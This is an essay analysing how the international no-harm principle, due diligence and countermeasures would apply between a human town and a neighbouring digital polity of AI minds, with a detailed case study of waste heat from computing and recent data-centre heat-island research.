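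Before a government authorises a risky activity, it must assess the possible harm to people, property and the environment in the other state. Customary law lets each state set the details of the assessment in its own law, provided the state carries it out with due diligence. The polity would therefore have considerable freedom in deciding how to assess its own activities. A treaty could set more exact requirements. The main treaty on such assessments, the Espoo Convention negotiated by European states, requires each one to cover at least nine items, including alternatives to the project, the option of doing nothing, the assumptions behind the predictions and the gaps in knowledge.

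If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state of origin must notify the state that may be harmed. Under Article 8, it must provide its analysis as well as the raw data. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. For minds running a hundred times faster than human brains, six months would feel like fifty years, so a digital polity would have good reason to negotiate a shorter period. The Court's 2025 account of notification includes no fixed period, and it would be hard to show that the six-month period is already part of customary law.

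If the polity gives no notice, the town's government can request it under Article 11, with a documented explanation of its concerns. The Commission says these must amount to "more than a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". The polity must either give notice or document its reasons for refusing. If those reasons don't satisfy the town's government, the two must consult. During the talks, the town's government can ask the polity to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable time.

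*Consultation* must be genuine, but it gives neither side a veto. The Commission took this from the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957, in which Spain objected to a French plan to divert water from a shared river system. A state that could block a project by refusing to agree might negotiate in bad faith indefinitely. If talks fail, the state of origin may therefore go ahead, but it must take the other state's interests into account, and the other state keeps any legal rights it has.

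Article 10 lists the factors that the two governments should weigh in looking for a fair solution:

- how great the risk of significant harm is, and whether means exist to prevent, reduce or repair it
- how important the activity is to the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to the other state
- the risk to the environment in particular, and whether anyone could restore it
- how far each state is prepared to contribute to the cost of prevention
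- whether the activity could still pay its way after the cost of prevention, and whether it could take place elsewhere or in another form
- what standards the affected state applies to similar activities of its own, and what standards are usual elsewhere

The list is open-ended, and the Commission assigned no weights to the factors. But it started from the position that the operator or the state of origin pays for prevention. An affected state contributes mainly when it wants more protection than the state of origin is obliged to provide.

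The comparison of benefits could cause trouble in the border example. The Commission supports this factor by quoting a German court that in 1927 weighed one state's advantage against the other's injury. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries would get far more well-being from a given resource than people can. If the two sides measured advantage that way, the polity's gain could outweigh almost anything the town might suffer. The polity might not win so easily, because the factor refers to social, economic and technical advantages for a state, and its drafters did not have the intensity of inhabitants' experience in mind. The factors also guide a negotiation about preventive measures and don't cancel the basic duty in Article 3. Still, the Article that lists the factors doesn't bar the polity from making the argument.

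### Whether due diligence is a duty of its own

A town that objects to the polity's cheap accountants or persuasive films might want to complain simply that the polity was careless about its effects on others. It can do so only if due diligence is a free-standing duty. If due diligence is instead a standard for how hard a state must try to meet some other duty, the town must first find a duty that covers lost business or changed opinions, and the duty to prevent environmental damage covers neither.

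Lawyers have not settled whether due diligence is an obligation in itself or a standard attached to other obligations. Ridings (2024) traces the idea to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality in war and the treatment of foreigners in *La diligence due en droit international*, the proposal that put the subject before the Commission. In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings (2026) explains that scholars later moved from the first view to the second. She asks whether the climate opinion has reopened the possibility of a general duty.

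The Commission took up the topic in May 2025 and appointed Ridings as Special Rapporteur, the member who drafts reports for the others to debate. In her introductory first report (A/CN.4/792, 4 March 2026), she reviews more than a century of practice and identifies questions for later. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that she acknowledges a lack of clarity in the field.

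The disagreement surfaced when the Commission debated the report in July. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026) complained that courts have long used due diligence and the prevention of harm almost interchangeably. He suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the prevention principle as its environmental form, with the significance threshold and the impact assessment. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied with the prevention principle.

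Oyarzábal also set out the rival view, which several states had put to the Court in the climate proceedings. On that view, due diligence has independent legal force, applies beyond the environment and requires no threshold of significant harm. He did not endorse it, but he warned that treating due diligence as nothing more than prevention would reduce it to what the 2001 articles already contain. He also doubted that environmental rules could simply be applied to other fields. The International Law Association, a private body of scholars and practitioners, had ended its study group on due diligence because, he said, the group could not find a workable method for comparing different areas of law.

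The 2025 opinion seems better read as treating due diligence as a standard. The Court named the duty to prevent significant harm and then described due diligence as "the required standard of conduct" for meeting it. A month later, the Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, adopted a resolution on areas beyond national jurisdiction that follows the same pattern. One article sets out the obligation to prevent harm, and the next requires due diligence in performing it. The broad sentence from Corfu Channel doesn't support a free-standing duty of due diligence either, because it protects the *rights* of other states, and a town has no obvious right to keep its customers.

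That could change, as the Commission will be working on the topic for years. States began debating its 2026 work at the General Assembly on 26 October, according to the United Nations' *Report of the International Law Commission*. If the Commission eventually recognised a general duty with no significance threshold, the polity and its neighbours would have a much wider range of possible complaints against each other.

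*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues on other grounds that states already have an international obligation to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI. It combines precaution, which it treats as a general principle of international law, with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. Since experts generally agree that the risk is above zero, and extinction would be irreversible, the paper holds that scientific uncertainty can't justify doing nothing.

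The duty that Druzin and colleagues propose rests on human rights law, which mainly concerns what a government owes to people, rather than on the no-harm rule between states. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. The climate opinion supports their argument insofar as it confirms that uncertainty does not excuse ignoring a plausible risk. It helps less with their claim that precaution supports a new obligation, because the Court used precaution to interpret an existing duty. A state worried about a neighbour's AI might do better to rely on the Commission's definition of risk, which includes a low probability of disaster, but it would still have to describe a physical route by which the disaster could reach its territory.

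### Whether better foresight means a heavier duty

Due diligence depends partly on what a state can do and what it knows. A digital polity might be able to forecast its effects on its neighbours far better than any human government has, so it could arguably be held to a stricter standard. No court has considered this argument.

1. The more a state is able to do to prevent harm, the more care it owes.
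2. The more a state knows about possible harm, or could find out, the more care it owes.
3. A digital polity could predict its effects on others more exactly than a human state could, and could do more to prevent them.
4. A digital polity therefore owes more care than a human state running the same activity with the same risk.

The idea that the care expected of a state depends on its capacity is older than environmental law. In the Alabama arbitration of 1872, the United States sought compensation from Britain for failing to stop the Confederacy from obtaining warships there. The United States argued that diligence should be proportionate to the "strength of the power which is to exercise it". Britain argued for the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. According to the Commission, the tribunal seemed persuaded by the broader American definition. In 2025, the Court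 stated that the diligence required of a state increases as it develops and its capacity grows.

The drafting history gives some support to the objection that this idea exists to protect weak states and was never meant to place unlimited demands on strong ones. As Pemmaraju recounts, a draft of the prevention articles would have presumed that a state knew about the dangers on its territory unless there was evidence to the contrary. Developing countries resisted. They had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, at a plant that an American company controlled, and said that they often lacked the means to discover such risks. But the Court went beyond a concession to poor countries. It held that developed states must meet a more demanding standard on climate change and that the standard depends on each state's own circumstances, and it set no upper limit. No court has had to deal with a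 state far more capable than all others.

The link between care and knowledge is also well established. Oyarzábal notes that the more technologically capable a state is, the more it ought to know. A state must also actively seek the scientific information it needs, so if a polity could have built a climate model and didn't, that counts against it. Without this duty, the standard might punish a polity for being well informed and reward one that avoided building a model in case it learned something inconvenient. But the duty only helps the town if it can show that such a model was feasible, which may be difficult for people who understand the polity's technology much less well than the polity does.

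The claim that a digital polity would have better foresight is the weakest part of the argument. A polity may know the output of its own machines to the watt and still not know which streets in the town have the most elderly people without air conditioning. The International Law Commission observes that the affected state may know better than anybody which places are vulnerable. At Trail, the witnesses for both governments had the wrong theory of how the gas travelled until the recorders showed otherwise, and more computing power would not have replaced the recorders. Human governments can also use advanced AI, and if the town's country could run the same forecasts about its own factories, it would owe the same extra care. The conclusion should therefore apply to any state with excellent forecasts and ample means, whether or not it is digital, though digital polities might often be such states.

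A human majority that disliked its digital neighbours could unfairly keep demanding new precautions from them, on the grounds that they were clever enough to manage it. Article 10 offers some protection, because its factors include the standards that the affected state applies to its own comparable activities. A country that let human-owned data centres release their heat freely would find it hard to justify demanding much more of the digital polity.

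Where the argument succeeds, "more care" means investigating more thoroughly, acting sooner and disclosing more. It does not lower the threshold of significant harm or turn the duty into a guarantee. In practice, though, the duty could come close to a guarantee, because a state that can foresee nearly every significant harm and easily prevent it will rarely have a good excuse when one occurs.

Better forecasts could also leave the neighbour worse off. Suppose both sides agree that warming the town by one degree would be significant. A human government whose forecasts may be wrong by up to 0.4 degrees has to aim below 0.6 to be sure of staying under the limit. A digital polity whose forecasts are accurate to 0.05 degrees could aim for almost 0.95 with the same confidence. The digital polity would have taken more care than the human government, but the town would be about a third of a degree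 hotter. The town would have no obvious complaint under the no-harm principle, because neighbours have to tolerate harm below the threshold. It would need to negotiate a lower limit.

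## Who would owe the duty and who would be protected by it

The town could negotiate a lower limit only with someone who could commit the digital polity to it. Under customary law, states owe each other a duty to prevent harm. A digital polity that wasn't a state might therefore owe the town nothing, and might have no claim of its own if the town's country harmed it.

### Whether the duty could bind a digital polity

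The usual test of statehood comes from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty among American states. It requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The polity in the border example has a government and 100 square kilometres of land, but a society whose minds rented space on servers in forty countries would have no territory. The criteria don't require the population to be human, but inhabitants who can merge, multiply or move to another continent overnight may not seem permanent. The capacity for foreign relations implies some independence, which is doubtful if a neighbour can switch the whole society off.

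Land would be the main practical obstacle. Almost all of it belongs to existing states, so one of them would have to give some up, and the Convention forbids its parties to recognise conquests. Under the Convention, a state exists whether or not others recognise it, but the uncertain standing of Kosovo and Somaliland suggests that recognition matters a lot in practice. If other states accepted the polity, the usual view is that existing customary law would bind it from the start. It would also gain the rights of an affected state.

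If the digital polity were not recognized, the town's country would probably turn to the human state that hosted the hardware. When two authorities claim jurisdiction over the same activity, the International Law Commission gives priority to the one whose territory it takes place in. A country that leased land to a digital polity and let it govern itself would still have to assess the heat, warn the town and regulate the machines. Buterin, writing about self-governing human communities in *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*, thinks the greatest risk to their host countries is reputational and diplomatic. The host of a digital polity would also risk legal responsibility. A prudent host would keep the power to inspect the cooling systems and shut them down, which would leave the polity less self-governing than its founders wanted.

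The host might reply that it had no real control over the polity. The leading authority on control is the International Court of Justice's *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971). The United Nations had ended South Africa's mandate to administer Namibia, and the Court held that South Africa had to leave. Until it left, South Africa remained answerable to other states because liability rested on "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title".

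This helps the town less than it seems to, because South Africa was undoubtedly a state and the Court was discussing the liability of states. Under its ruling, a state can be liable for territory it controls without good title, but the liable party must still be a state. The Court's reasoning fits this case better than its wording does, since whoever controls the machines is best placed to cool them.

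The Commission excuses a state with jurisdiction if it can show that another state had effectively ousted it. A country that chose to grant autonomy could hardly claim that. If the polity had broken away by force, its former host might have a good excuse, but there might be no other state to owe the duty in its place. Tsagourias's *Responsibility of non-state rulers in areas of limited statehood* proposes filling such gaps by holding the non-state rulers themselves responsible, in some circumstances jointly with states.

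Lawyers call territories that govern themselves without recognition "de facto regimes". Berkes (2026), in *International Law without Statehood*, studied six of them in the former Soviet Union. The European Court of Human Rights consistently attributes their conduct to the outside state that backs them, Russia or Armenia, even though the degree of control is disputed in almost every case. By analogy, a country that supplied a digital polity with chips, power and protection might be responsible for the heat the polity released, even if the polity was on another country's territory. But these are human rights cases, and another court might require stronger proof of control.

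Some lawyers place duties on de facto regimes themselves. Richter (2023) describes Taiwan as a "stabilised de facto regime", a partial subject of international law that bears responsibility and can make agreements. Völkerrechtsblog's *Just like Ukraine but worse* adds that the UN Charter's ban on the use of force both binds and protects such regimes. *Obligations of De-Facto Regimes* more cautiously describes their legal position as indeterminate. They presumably have some rights and obligations, but lawyers still need to work out which. The no-harm principle would be a reasonable candidate for one of these obligations, but a treaty with the polity would avoid the need to argue that it applies.

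A treaty could set a temperature limit, a price for exceeding it and a tribunal to hear disputes, but the law might bar one if the polity was created unlawfully. After the Namibia ruling, UN members had to avoid treaties in which South Africa claimed to act for Namibia, and business dealings that might entrench its rule there. States have a similar duty not to recognise a situation created by a serious breach of a fundamental rule, such as the ban on aggression. The town's country might therefore be unable to make a treaty with a polity that had seized its land, even if that was the neighbour it most needed to bind.

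The Court allowed an exception so that non-recognition would not deprive the inhabitants of the benefits of international cooperation. Registrations of births, deaths and marriages therefore remain valid. For a digital polity, the exception might cover records of who had copied themselves or merged. It might also cover an agreement to limit heat if the agreement protected people on both sides. Neither would be certain, because states often read the exception narrowly. Berkes cites a Ukrainian court that refused to recognise even a divorce granted in occupied Crimea.

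In practice, neighbours often have to deal with whoever controls the territory. No other state recognised the Taliban government when it began the Qosh Tepa Canal in 2022. The canal will draw on a river that Central Asian countries also use. *Taliban Say Second-Phase Excavation on Qosh Tepa Canal Is 99% Complete* (Jalolova, 2026) reports that the government has nearly finished digging the second phase, and *Afghanistan Advances Qosh Tepa Canal While Urging Regional Water Cooperation* (Pannier, 2026) gives 2028 as the planned completion date. The Central Asian countries can at least say that Afghanistan is a state, with a state's duties, whoever governs it, but the town could not say this of an unrecognised polity.

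If a human state still supervises the digital polity, that state's responsibility is probably enough and requires no new law. If the polity really governs itself, a treaty between it and its host looks safer than waiting for recognition.

### Persons, property or neither

The International Law Commission defines harm as harm to "persons, property or the environment", a definition it calls self-explanatory in its commentary. Its *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), a companion text on compensation, define a victim as any natural or legal person, or any state, that suffers damage. A natural person is normally a human being, and a legal person is a body, such as a company, to which the law grants rights.

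Suppose an explosion in the town's country destroys a building across the border that housed a thousand digital minds.

If the minds are natural persons, this is *loss of life*, and a thousand deaths would be significant on any view. But if the polity restores everyone from copies made the night before, each mind has arguably survived and lost only a day. Bostrom and Shulman similarly compare survival through brain emulation to waking from a coma. The lost day could still be serious, because a mind running a hundred times faster than a human brain would lose a hundred days of experience.

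If the minds are property, the claim belongs to their owner, and its size depends on what the minds were worth. With good backups, the loss is roughly the cost of the building and machines plus a day's income. Someone who steals a mind by copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner loses only exclusive use. Bostrom and Shulman think such piracy could amount to kidnapping. They also point out that a state's wealth might consist largely of the intellectual property its minds embody, in which case a single theft could ruin the state.

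The polity could compromise by registering every mind as a legal person, as countries register companies. Each mind could then claim for property it had lost. It is less clear that it could claim for its own deletion, because a company cannot suffer "loss of life or personal injury".

If the minds are *neither persons nor property*, the claim covers little more than the building and machines. Bostrom and Shulman describe an attacker who replaces a population of digital minds, leaves the hardware intact and takes over what it produces. If the minds had neither status, that attacker would have killed a whole society without damaging anything covered by the Commission's definition. The claim could not rest on environmental damage either, because the Institut de Droit International defines the environment as the Earth's natural elements, such as water, air, soil, animals and plants, which would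 exclude a computing environment.

International law has no rule for choosing among these answers, and the polity's courts might well choose differently from the town's. The 2006 principles recommend that foreign victims have access to remedies at least as good as those for domestic victims of the same incident. In a country that treats its own AI systems as property, this could mean giving the polity's citizens whatever the owner of damaged software would get. The principles also rule out discrimination "such as" that based on nationality, domicile or residence, so a sympathetic court could add discrimination based on whether a mind runs on a brain or a chip. That would be a new step, though it is close to a moral principle that Bostrom and Shulman propose.

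A polity that was a state could avoid part of this problem by claiming for its own injury. The no-harm duty is owed to states, and losing its entire population would presumably injure a state. The law on diplomatic protection, under which a state takes up an injury to one of its nationals, leaves some room for this argument. The Commission's articles on the subject, which the UN General Assembly discussed in 2006, left open whether the state acts in its own right, in the individual's, or both. The status of the minds would still affect how much the polity could recover.

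A polity that was not a state would have to rely on its host state to complain, and the host might choose not to. If the host itself did the damage, the harm would not cross a border, so the no-harm principle would not apply.

### When humans harm the polity

Suppose now that the polity is a state that shares a river with the town's country and depends on that country for some of its power.

If the polity's electricity supply fails, its legal complaint depends on the cause. The Commission limits its articles to harm that follows from an activity's physical nature and not from "an intervening policy decision". The articles therefore cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode, but not the risk that somebody will fire the weapons. They would cover a surge from a badly maintained substation in the town that crossed the border and burned out the polity's equipment. If the town's government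 ordered engineers to cut the power, the articles would not apply, even if every mind in the polity stopped, and the polity would have to rely on a supply agreement. Bombing the power line would violate the ban on force, which would protect the polity even if it were only a stabilised de facto regime.

*Warmer cooling water* is an easier case in law, because heat in a shared river is a physical effect of the kind the articles were written for, but the harm might be small. A human power station that put one gigawatt of waste heat into the river would warm it by about 6 degrees Celsius. A polity that cooled its machines by evaporation would need only about 1 per cent more water, since nearly all the cooling comes from turning water into vapour. The effect on the polity would be detectable but probably not significant, although fish might die. If the polity instead pumped cold river water past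 its machines and returned it, 6 degrees could force it to run them more slowly. The minds might not feel any slower, but they would get less done by the town's calendar, and the polity could claim for the loss to its industry.

Malware is harder to classify. The Commission requires the harm to arise "in response to a natural law", and a malicious program does nothing until it reaches a machine with the right flaw. But it could make cooling pumps run until they burned out, and erasing a mind physically changes the memory that held it. An accidental release from a research laboratory is probably the polity's best case, because it resembles the escape of a virus. The articles also cover unlikely disasters, which could matter here. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that cyberattacks might tend to exploit flaws that many machines share, and that rare, very large events could account for much of the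 expected damage.

For a deliberate attack by private hackers, the polity would do better to rely on the Corfu Channel judgment. A government that knew people on its territory were breaking into the polity's machines, and let them continue, would be allowing its territory to be used for acts contrary to another state's rights. This duty applies even if the attack has no physical consequences, but only if the government knew about it. The polity might struggle to show where an attack came from, let alone who knew about it.

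### What would make either side comply

Neither side could take the other to an international court without its consent, and only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice. Arbitration can include parties that are not states. In 2009 a tribunal in The Hague ruled on the boundaries of the Abyei area in a dispute between Sudan's government and a rebel movement, which had both agreed to arbitrate.

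If there is no tribunal, an injured state can take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its own obligations but are lawful when used to make another state stop a breach and repair the damage. Suppose the polity had carelessly overheated the town, and the town's country had a treaty obligation to supply some of the polity's power. Under the International Law Commission's (2001) rules, the country would first have to demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It could then suspend the supply, provided the response was proportionate, temporary and as far as possible reversible. If the polity turned out not to have broken the law, the country would itself be in breach. If the country had never promised to supply power, it could stop selling without meeting these conditions, because they don't apply to unfriendly acts that break no obligation.

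The status of digital minds would matter here too, because countermeasures must not violate fundamental human rights. If the minds are persons, switching off a thousand of them would be very hard to justify as a response to warm air, though it might be proportionate if they are property. The polity's opponents could point out that a pause is reversible, at least for minds with safe storage, but few people would accept that argument in defence of a government that put its neighbours into a coma.

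There is a fairly strong case that reciprocity could sustain the rules while each side depends on the other. The polity needs water, spare parts and a network free of malware, and the town needs cool air and the same water. Each would be the state of origin in some disputes and the affected state in others, so a rule that was too lax or too strict would eventually hurt whoever had argued for it. The American mining industry had a similar reason to fear a strict ruling at Trail. A countermeasure also doesn't have to be of the same kind as the breach, so a town that can't heat the polity in return can withhold something else. The Commission rejected that limit partly because an injured state may be unable to respond in kind.

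This fails if the polity needs nothing from the town's country. With its own solar farms, chip factories and air cooling, the polity would have little to fear from anything that country could withhold, and the heat would still reach the town. The Commission acknowledges that inequality between states makes the abuse of countermeasures more likely. Its conditions restrain a strong state that wants to punish a weak one, but they give the weak state no leverage. Bostrom and Shulman think a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could quickly outgrow the rest and leave them powerless in a conflict, and it might then be able to coerce them at little loss to itself. They also mention contractarian theories, which derive moral duties from terms the parties would agree to. On those theories, an AI that could greatly help or harm humans may deserve more weight, and by the same reasoning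 humans who could do neither to the AI would deserve less.

A polity that did not need the town might still obey the law to protect its reputation with other states or other digital polities, or simply out of habit. Berkes collected 48 decisions in which courts of the six unrecognised regimes referred to international law, and found that the regimes tended to copy the approach of the state they were most closely tied to. A digital polity that grew out of a human country might likewise keep its legal habits after it stopped needing the country's water. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the courts in the study rarely applied international law in earnest. A polity could also just as easily inherit bad habits.

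A firmer safeguard would be an agreement made while both sides still needed each other, with AIs to enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest two ways to make such treaty bots trustworthy. The parties could build one together, but this fails if one side can't detect flaws that the other has hidden in it. Or the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side inspect it, but this works only if the less capable side can build one that is good enough. If the town's country waited until the polity needed nothing from it, its engineers might be unable to do either without help from an advanced AI they could trust.

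## Waste heat: the spillover closest to the smelter's fumes

An agreement between the town's country and the digital polity would probably start with heat, the spillover most like the smelter's fumes. Heat is harder to deal with, though, because nearly all of what a computer produces has to be released somewhere, whereas the smelting company could turn much of its sulphur into acid.

### Why computers turn electricity into heat

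A chip works by moving small electric charges on and off its transistors, and the current warms the circuits. Fans use energy to move air, which warms slightly as friction slows it. A little energy leaves the building as light in optical fibres or as radio signals, but the results of calculations carry away almost none. The polity's heat output therefore closely matches its electricity use, regardless of what its inhabitants are thinking about.

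Better chips use less energy for the same computing, but physics sets a minimum. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. A bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it leaves it in the same state whichever one it started in. That lowers the memory's entropy, roughly its disorder, by *k* ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

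At room temperature the minimum is about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) estimate that today's logic operations typically use 100,000 times that, and note that the minimum strictly applies only to an idealised, slow computer. If engineers could close the whole gap, the polity could do all its present thinking on about 100 kilowatts, and the town would have no grounds for complaint. The polity could instead do 100,000 times as much thinking on the same 10 gigawatts. Zhu and Zhu expect efficiency gains to feed growth in this way, and minds that can copy themselves would have an unusually strong reason to use the capacity they saved.

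Power stations also release heat. A gas plant turns roughly half of its fuel's energy into electricity, and a nuclear plant about a third. If the polity generated its power on its own land, it would release about 20 gigawatts of heat in total with gas, or 30 with nuclear power.

### Heat in the treaties on pollution

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines marine pollution as the introduction by people of "substances or energy" into the sea, directly or indirectly, with actual or likely harmful effects. The 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, whose members are mostly European and North American states, uses the same phrase in its definition of air pollution. A lawyer for the town could therefore call heat a pollutant under either definition, but only if it does harm or, in the case of the sea, is likely to.

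Neither treaty fits the border example well. The air convention defines pollution as "long-range" when it has travelled so far that people generally can't tell one source from another, but residents of a town 5 kilometres downwind would know where their warm air came from. The convention's later protocols limit sulphur, nitrogen oxides and several other substances, but not heat.

The law of the sea applies only to heat that reaches the sea. Heat in the shared river might count, because the law's definition of marine pollution includes estuaries. If machines released heat on a planetary scale, much of it would reach the sea anyway, because the ocean absorbs about nine-tenths of the energy that accumulates as the Earth warms. In its 2024 climate opinion, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea by introducing heat as well as carbon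 dioxide, and waste heat from machines would enter the sea more directly.

Even if the polity joined neither treaty, the definitions would help the town as evidence that many states already regard heat as a possible form of cross-border pollution. The customary no-harm principle doesn't depend on the word "pollution."

### What the data-centre studies can show about cause

Whether computers heat places several kilometres away is a question of fact, and researchers studying ordinary data centres gave very different answers in 2026.

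In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) used satellite readings of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024, on a grid of 500-metre squares. From a database of more than 11,000 data centres, they kept the 8,472 outside dense cities, where other heat sources would have confused the results. They removed seasonal swings and compared each site's temperature after opening with its average before. The surface was 2.07°C warmer on average, and using ten years of earlier readings instead of one hardly changed the figure. They found a 1°C rise as far away as 4.5 kilometres and some effect out to 10 kilometres, and counted up to 343 million people within 10 kilometres of the sites.

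If waste heat from the servers caused this warming, people several kilometres from an ordinary data centre might already have a complaint. The study shows that the surface warmed at about the time a data centre opened, but it compares each place only with its own past. Without a comparison group, such as new warehouses, it can't separate the effect of the servers' heat from that of the new roofs, car parks and access roads. It is also odd that every site warmed by at least 0.3°C, because ordinary weather should have left a few of the thousands of sites cooler than before.

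The blogger Masley argued that the satellites had simply recorded hot buildings and paving. These can be 20°C hotter than grass on a sunny day, so covering a tenth of a 500-metre square with them would raise its average temperature by 2°C even if every server was off. Masley also calculated that the heat from a 100-megawatt data centre, spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometres, would come to about 12.5 watts per square metre. Marinoni and colleagues found the ground about 1.5°C warmer at that distance, but maintaining that warming would take at least 15 watts per square metre, because warmer ground loses heat faster. In practice, most of the heat rises or blows away, and Masley estimates that the rest would warm the ground by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

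Most of the sites were much smaller than 100 megawatts, at around 10 to 20 according to Judge (2026) in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*. That smaller size makes the servers an even less likely cause, though Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and so has an interest in the industry's reputation.

The critics have more trouble explaining why the average temperature jumped when the data centres opened and then stayed flat. Masley first suggested that builders add the roof and car park last, but withdrew this after hearing from people who knew more about construction, and now calls the jump a mystery. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, since operators usually fill a new data centre with servers over months or years.

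A study with control sites appeared in November. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports that a team led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation followed 12 data centres near Tokyo through 13 years of satellite images. By day, the ground cooled by about 2°C after a data centre was built, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields had. At night, when heat from the servers should be easiest to detect, the change above the buildings was negligible, and whole clusters warmed by less than 0.3°C. In tests in drier and continental climates, night-time warming began during construction, before any servers were running. Jing's team calculated that the warming in the earlier study would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centres can release.

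This is better evidence about cause, because it has a comparison group and separates construction from operation. It also weakens part of Masley's explanation, because the new roofs near Tokyo made the surface cooler. The critics agree that the servers did not cause the 2°C rise but disagree about what did. All these satellite studies measure ground temperature, while people in a town mostly feel air temperature.

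Between June and October 2025, David Sailor's team at Arizona State University drove cars fitted with fast thermometers upwind and downwind of four Phoenix data centres at the same time, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers*. The sites drew 36 to 169 megawatts and blew out air 8 to 14°C hotter than their surroundings. Construction Dive reports that downwind air was on average 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than upwind air, and at most 2.2°C warmer. The team could detect the difference up to about 500 metres away.

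Measuring both sides at once rules out the season, the weather and the general warmth of the city as causes of the temperature difference. The building itself could still contribute, because air crossing a hot roof and a car park picks up some heat from them as well as from the cooling fans. To isolate the servers' effect, the team would have to repeat the drives around a similar building without servers, or check whether the difference rises and falls with the electrical load. Sailor said before publication that the result remained anecdotal because it depends so much on wind, turbulence and the time of day.

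The Phoenix and Tokyo results are compatible. Jing's team also accepts that exhaust can warm the air by up to 1°C within a few hundred metres of large cooling vents in dry climates. Data centres of today's size probably warm the air slightly within a few streets, but there is no good evidence that their heat warms land kilometres away.

Clusters of data centres may cause more warming than single ones. CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* (2026) reports that researchers think Slough's residents are probably feeling the heat from its data centres. In *Spatially concentrated heat emissions from data centers lead to localized urban warming*, Hu, Shehabi and colleagues used a weather model to simulate California in July 2023 with and without heat from data centres. Since only the heat differs, this design gives the clearest evidence of cause, but only within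 the model. The model's 4-kilometre squares are too coarse to show a plume crossing a street, and its winds were faster than the measured ones, which may have diluted the heat too much.

California's data centres together gave off about 5.6 gigawatts that month. The polity would release nearly twice as much from an area only a little larger than six of the model's squares.

### The polity's heat in different weather

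Sailor puts the heat from ordinary buildings at 10 to 20 watts per square metre and from energy-intensive ones at about 100. The average over the polity's land is also about 100. For comparison, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. At the 2,000 to 6,000 watts per square metre that Sailor gives for a good-sized data centre, the machines might need only 2 to 5 square kilometres, and the polity could put them on the side furthest from the town.

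How much the town warms depends mainly on how much air the heat mixes into. Suppose the polity is a square 10 kilometres across, the wind blows straight towards the town, and the heat mixes evenly into the lowest layer of air. The warming is then

Δ*T* = *Q* / (*ρ c u h w*)

where *Q* is the heat (10¹⁰ watts), *ρ* the density of air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), *c* its specific heat (1,005 joules per kilogram per degree), *u* the wind speed, *h* the depth of the mixed layer and *w* the width of the polity (10,000 metres).

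| Weather | Wind speed | Depth of mixed air | Warming from 10 GW | Heat that would cause 1°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy afternoon | 5 m/s | 1,500 m | 0.1°C | 90 GW |
| Morning, light wind | 3 m/s | 500 m | 0.6°C | 18 GW |
| Clear night, light wind | 2 m/s | 100 m | 4.1°C | 2.4 GW |

These are rough estimates. The night-time figure is probably too high, because very hot exhaust would rise through such a shallow layer and the ground would absorb some of the heat. But the pattern is the same as at Trail, where still air let the gas build up overnight.

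Heat in the middle of a plume 10 kilometres wide would travel much further than the 500 metres observed in Phoenix. Cooler air mixes into a narrow plume from the sides as well as from above, but in the middle of such a wide plume, nearly all the dilution has to come from above.

The town would therefore have a good claim under the no-harm principle for certain hours of the year. The polity controls the machines, and anyone who understands them can foresee the heat. A tenth of a degree on a windy afternoon is unlikely to count as significant harm. Several degrees on a summer night could put elderly people in hospital, and even half the figure in the table might do so. The Arizona researchers point out that even one degree Fahrenheit can make whole neighbourhoods use more air conditioning, which puts still more heat into the air.

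Human practice gives little guidance on the impact assessment the polity would owe before switching on. Judge writes that planning regimes all require environmental analysis, often including simulations of heat around the site, but Harper reports that no major data-centre market requires a temperature assessment before construction. Even if Harper is right, the fact that human companies never had to do one would be a weak excuse for the polity to skip it, because a 10-gigawatt source is much more dangerous than anything those companies run.

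### A cap on heat for one neighbour

An emission limit that changes with the weather, like the smelter's, would suit this problem well. If the two sides agreed that the polity must not warm the town by more than 1°C, the last column of the table would be a first draft of the limits. The polity could run at full power on most days but would have to keep its heat output to 2.4 gigawatts or less on clear nights with little wind.

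It could do that by running its minds more slowly until morning, or by storing the heat. Holding back 7.6 gigawatts for eight hours means storing about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ joules, enough to warm 1.3 million cubic metres of water by 40°C. A covered pond 360 metres square and 10 metres deep would hold that water. If the polity released the stored heat over eight hours the next day, its total output would be 17.6 gigawatts, just within the limit for a light morning wind. Sailor also suggests stronger vertical fans, which push the exhaust higher so that it disperses before it reaches anyone. Evaporative cooling would help too, though it would use water. A polity that used none of these options would find it hard to claim due diligence.

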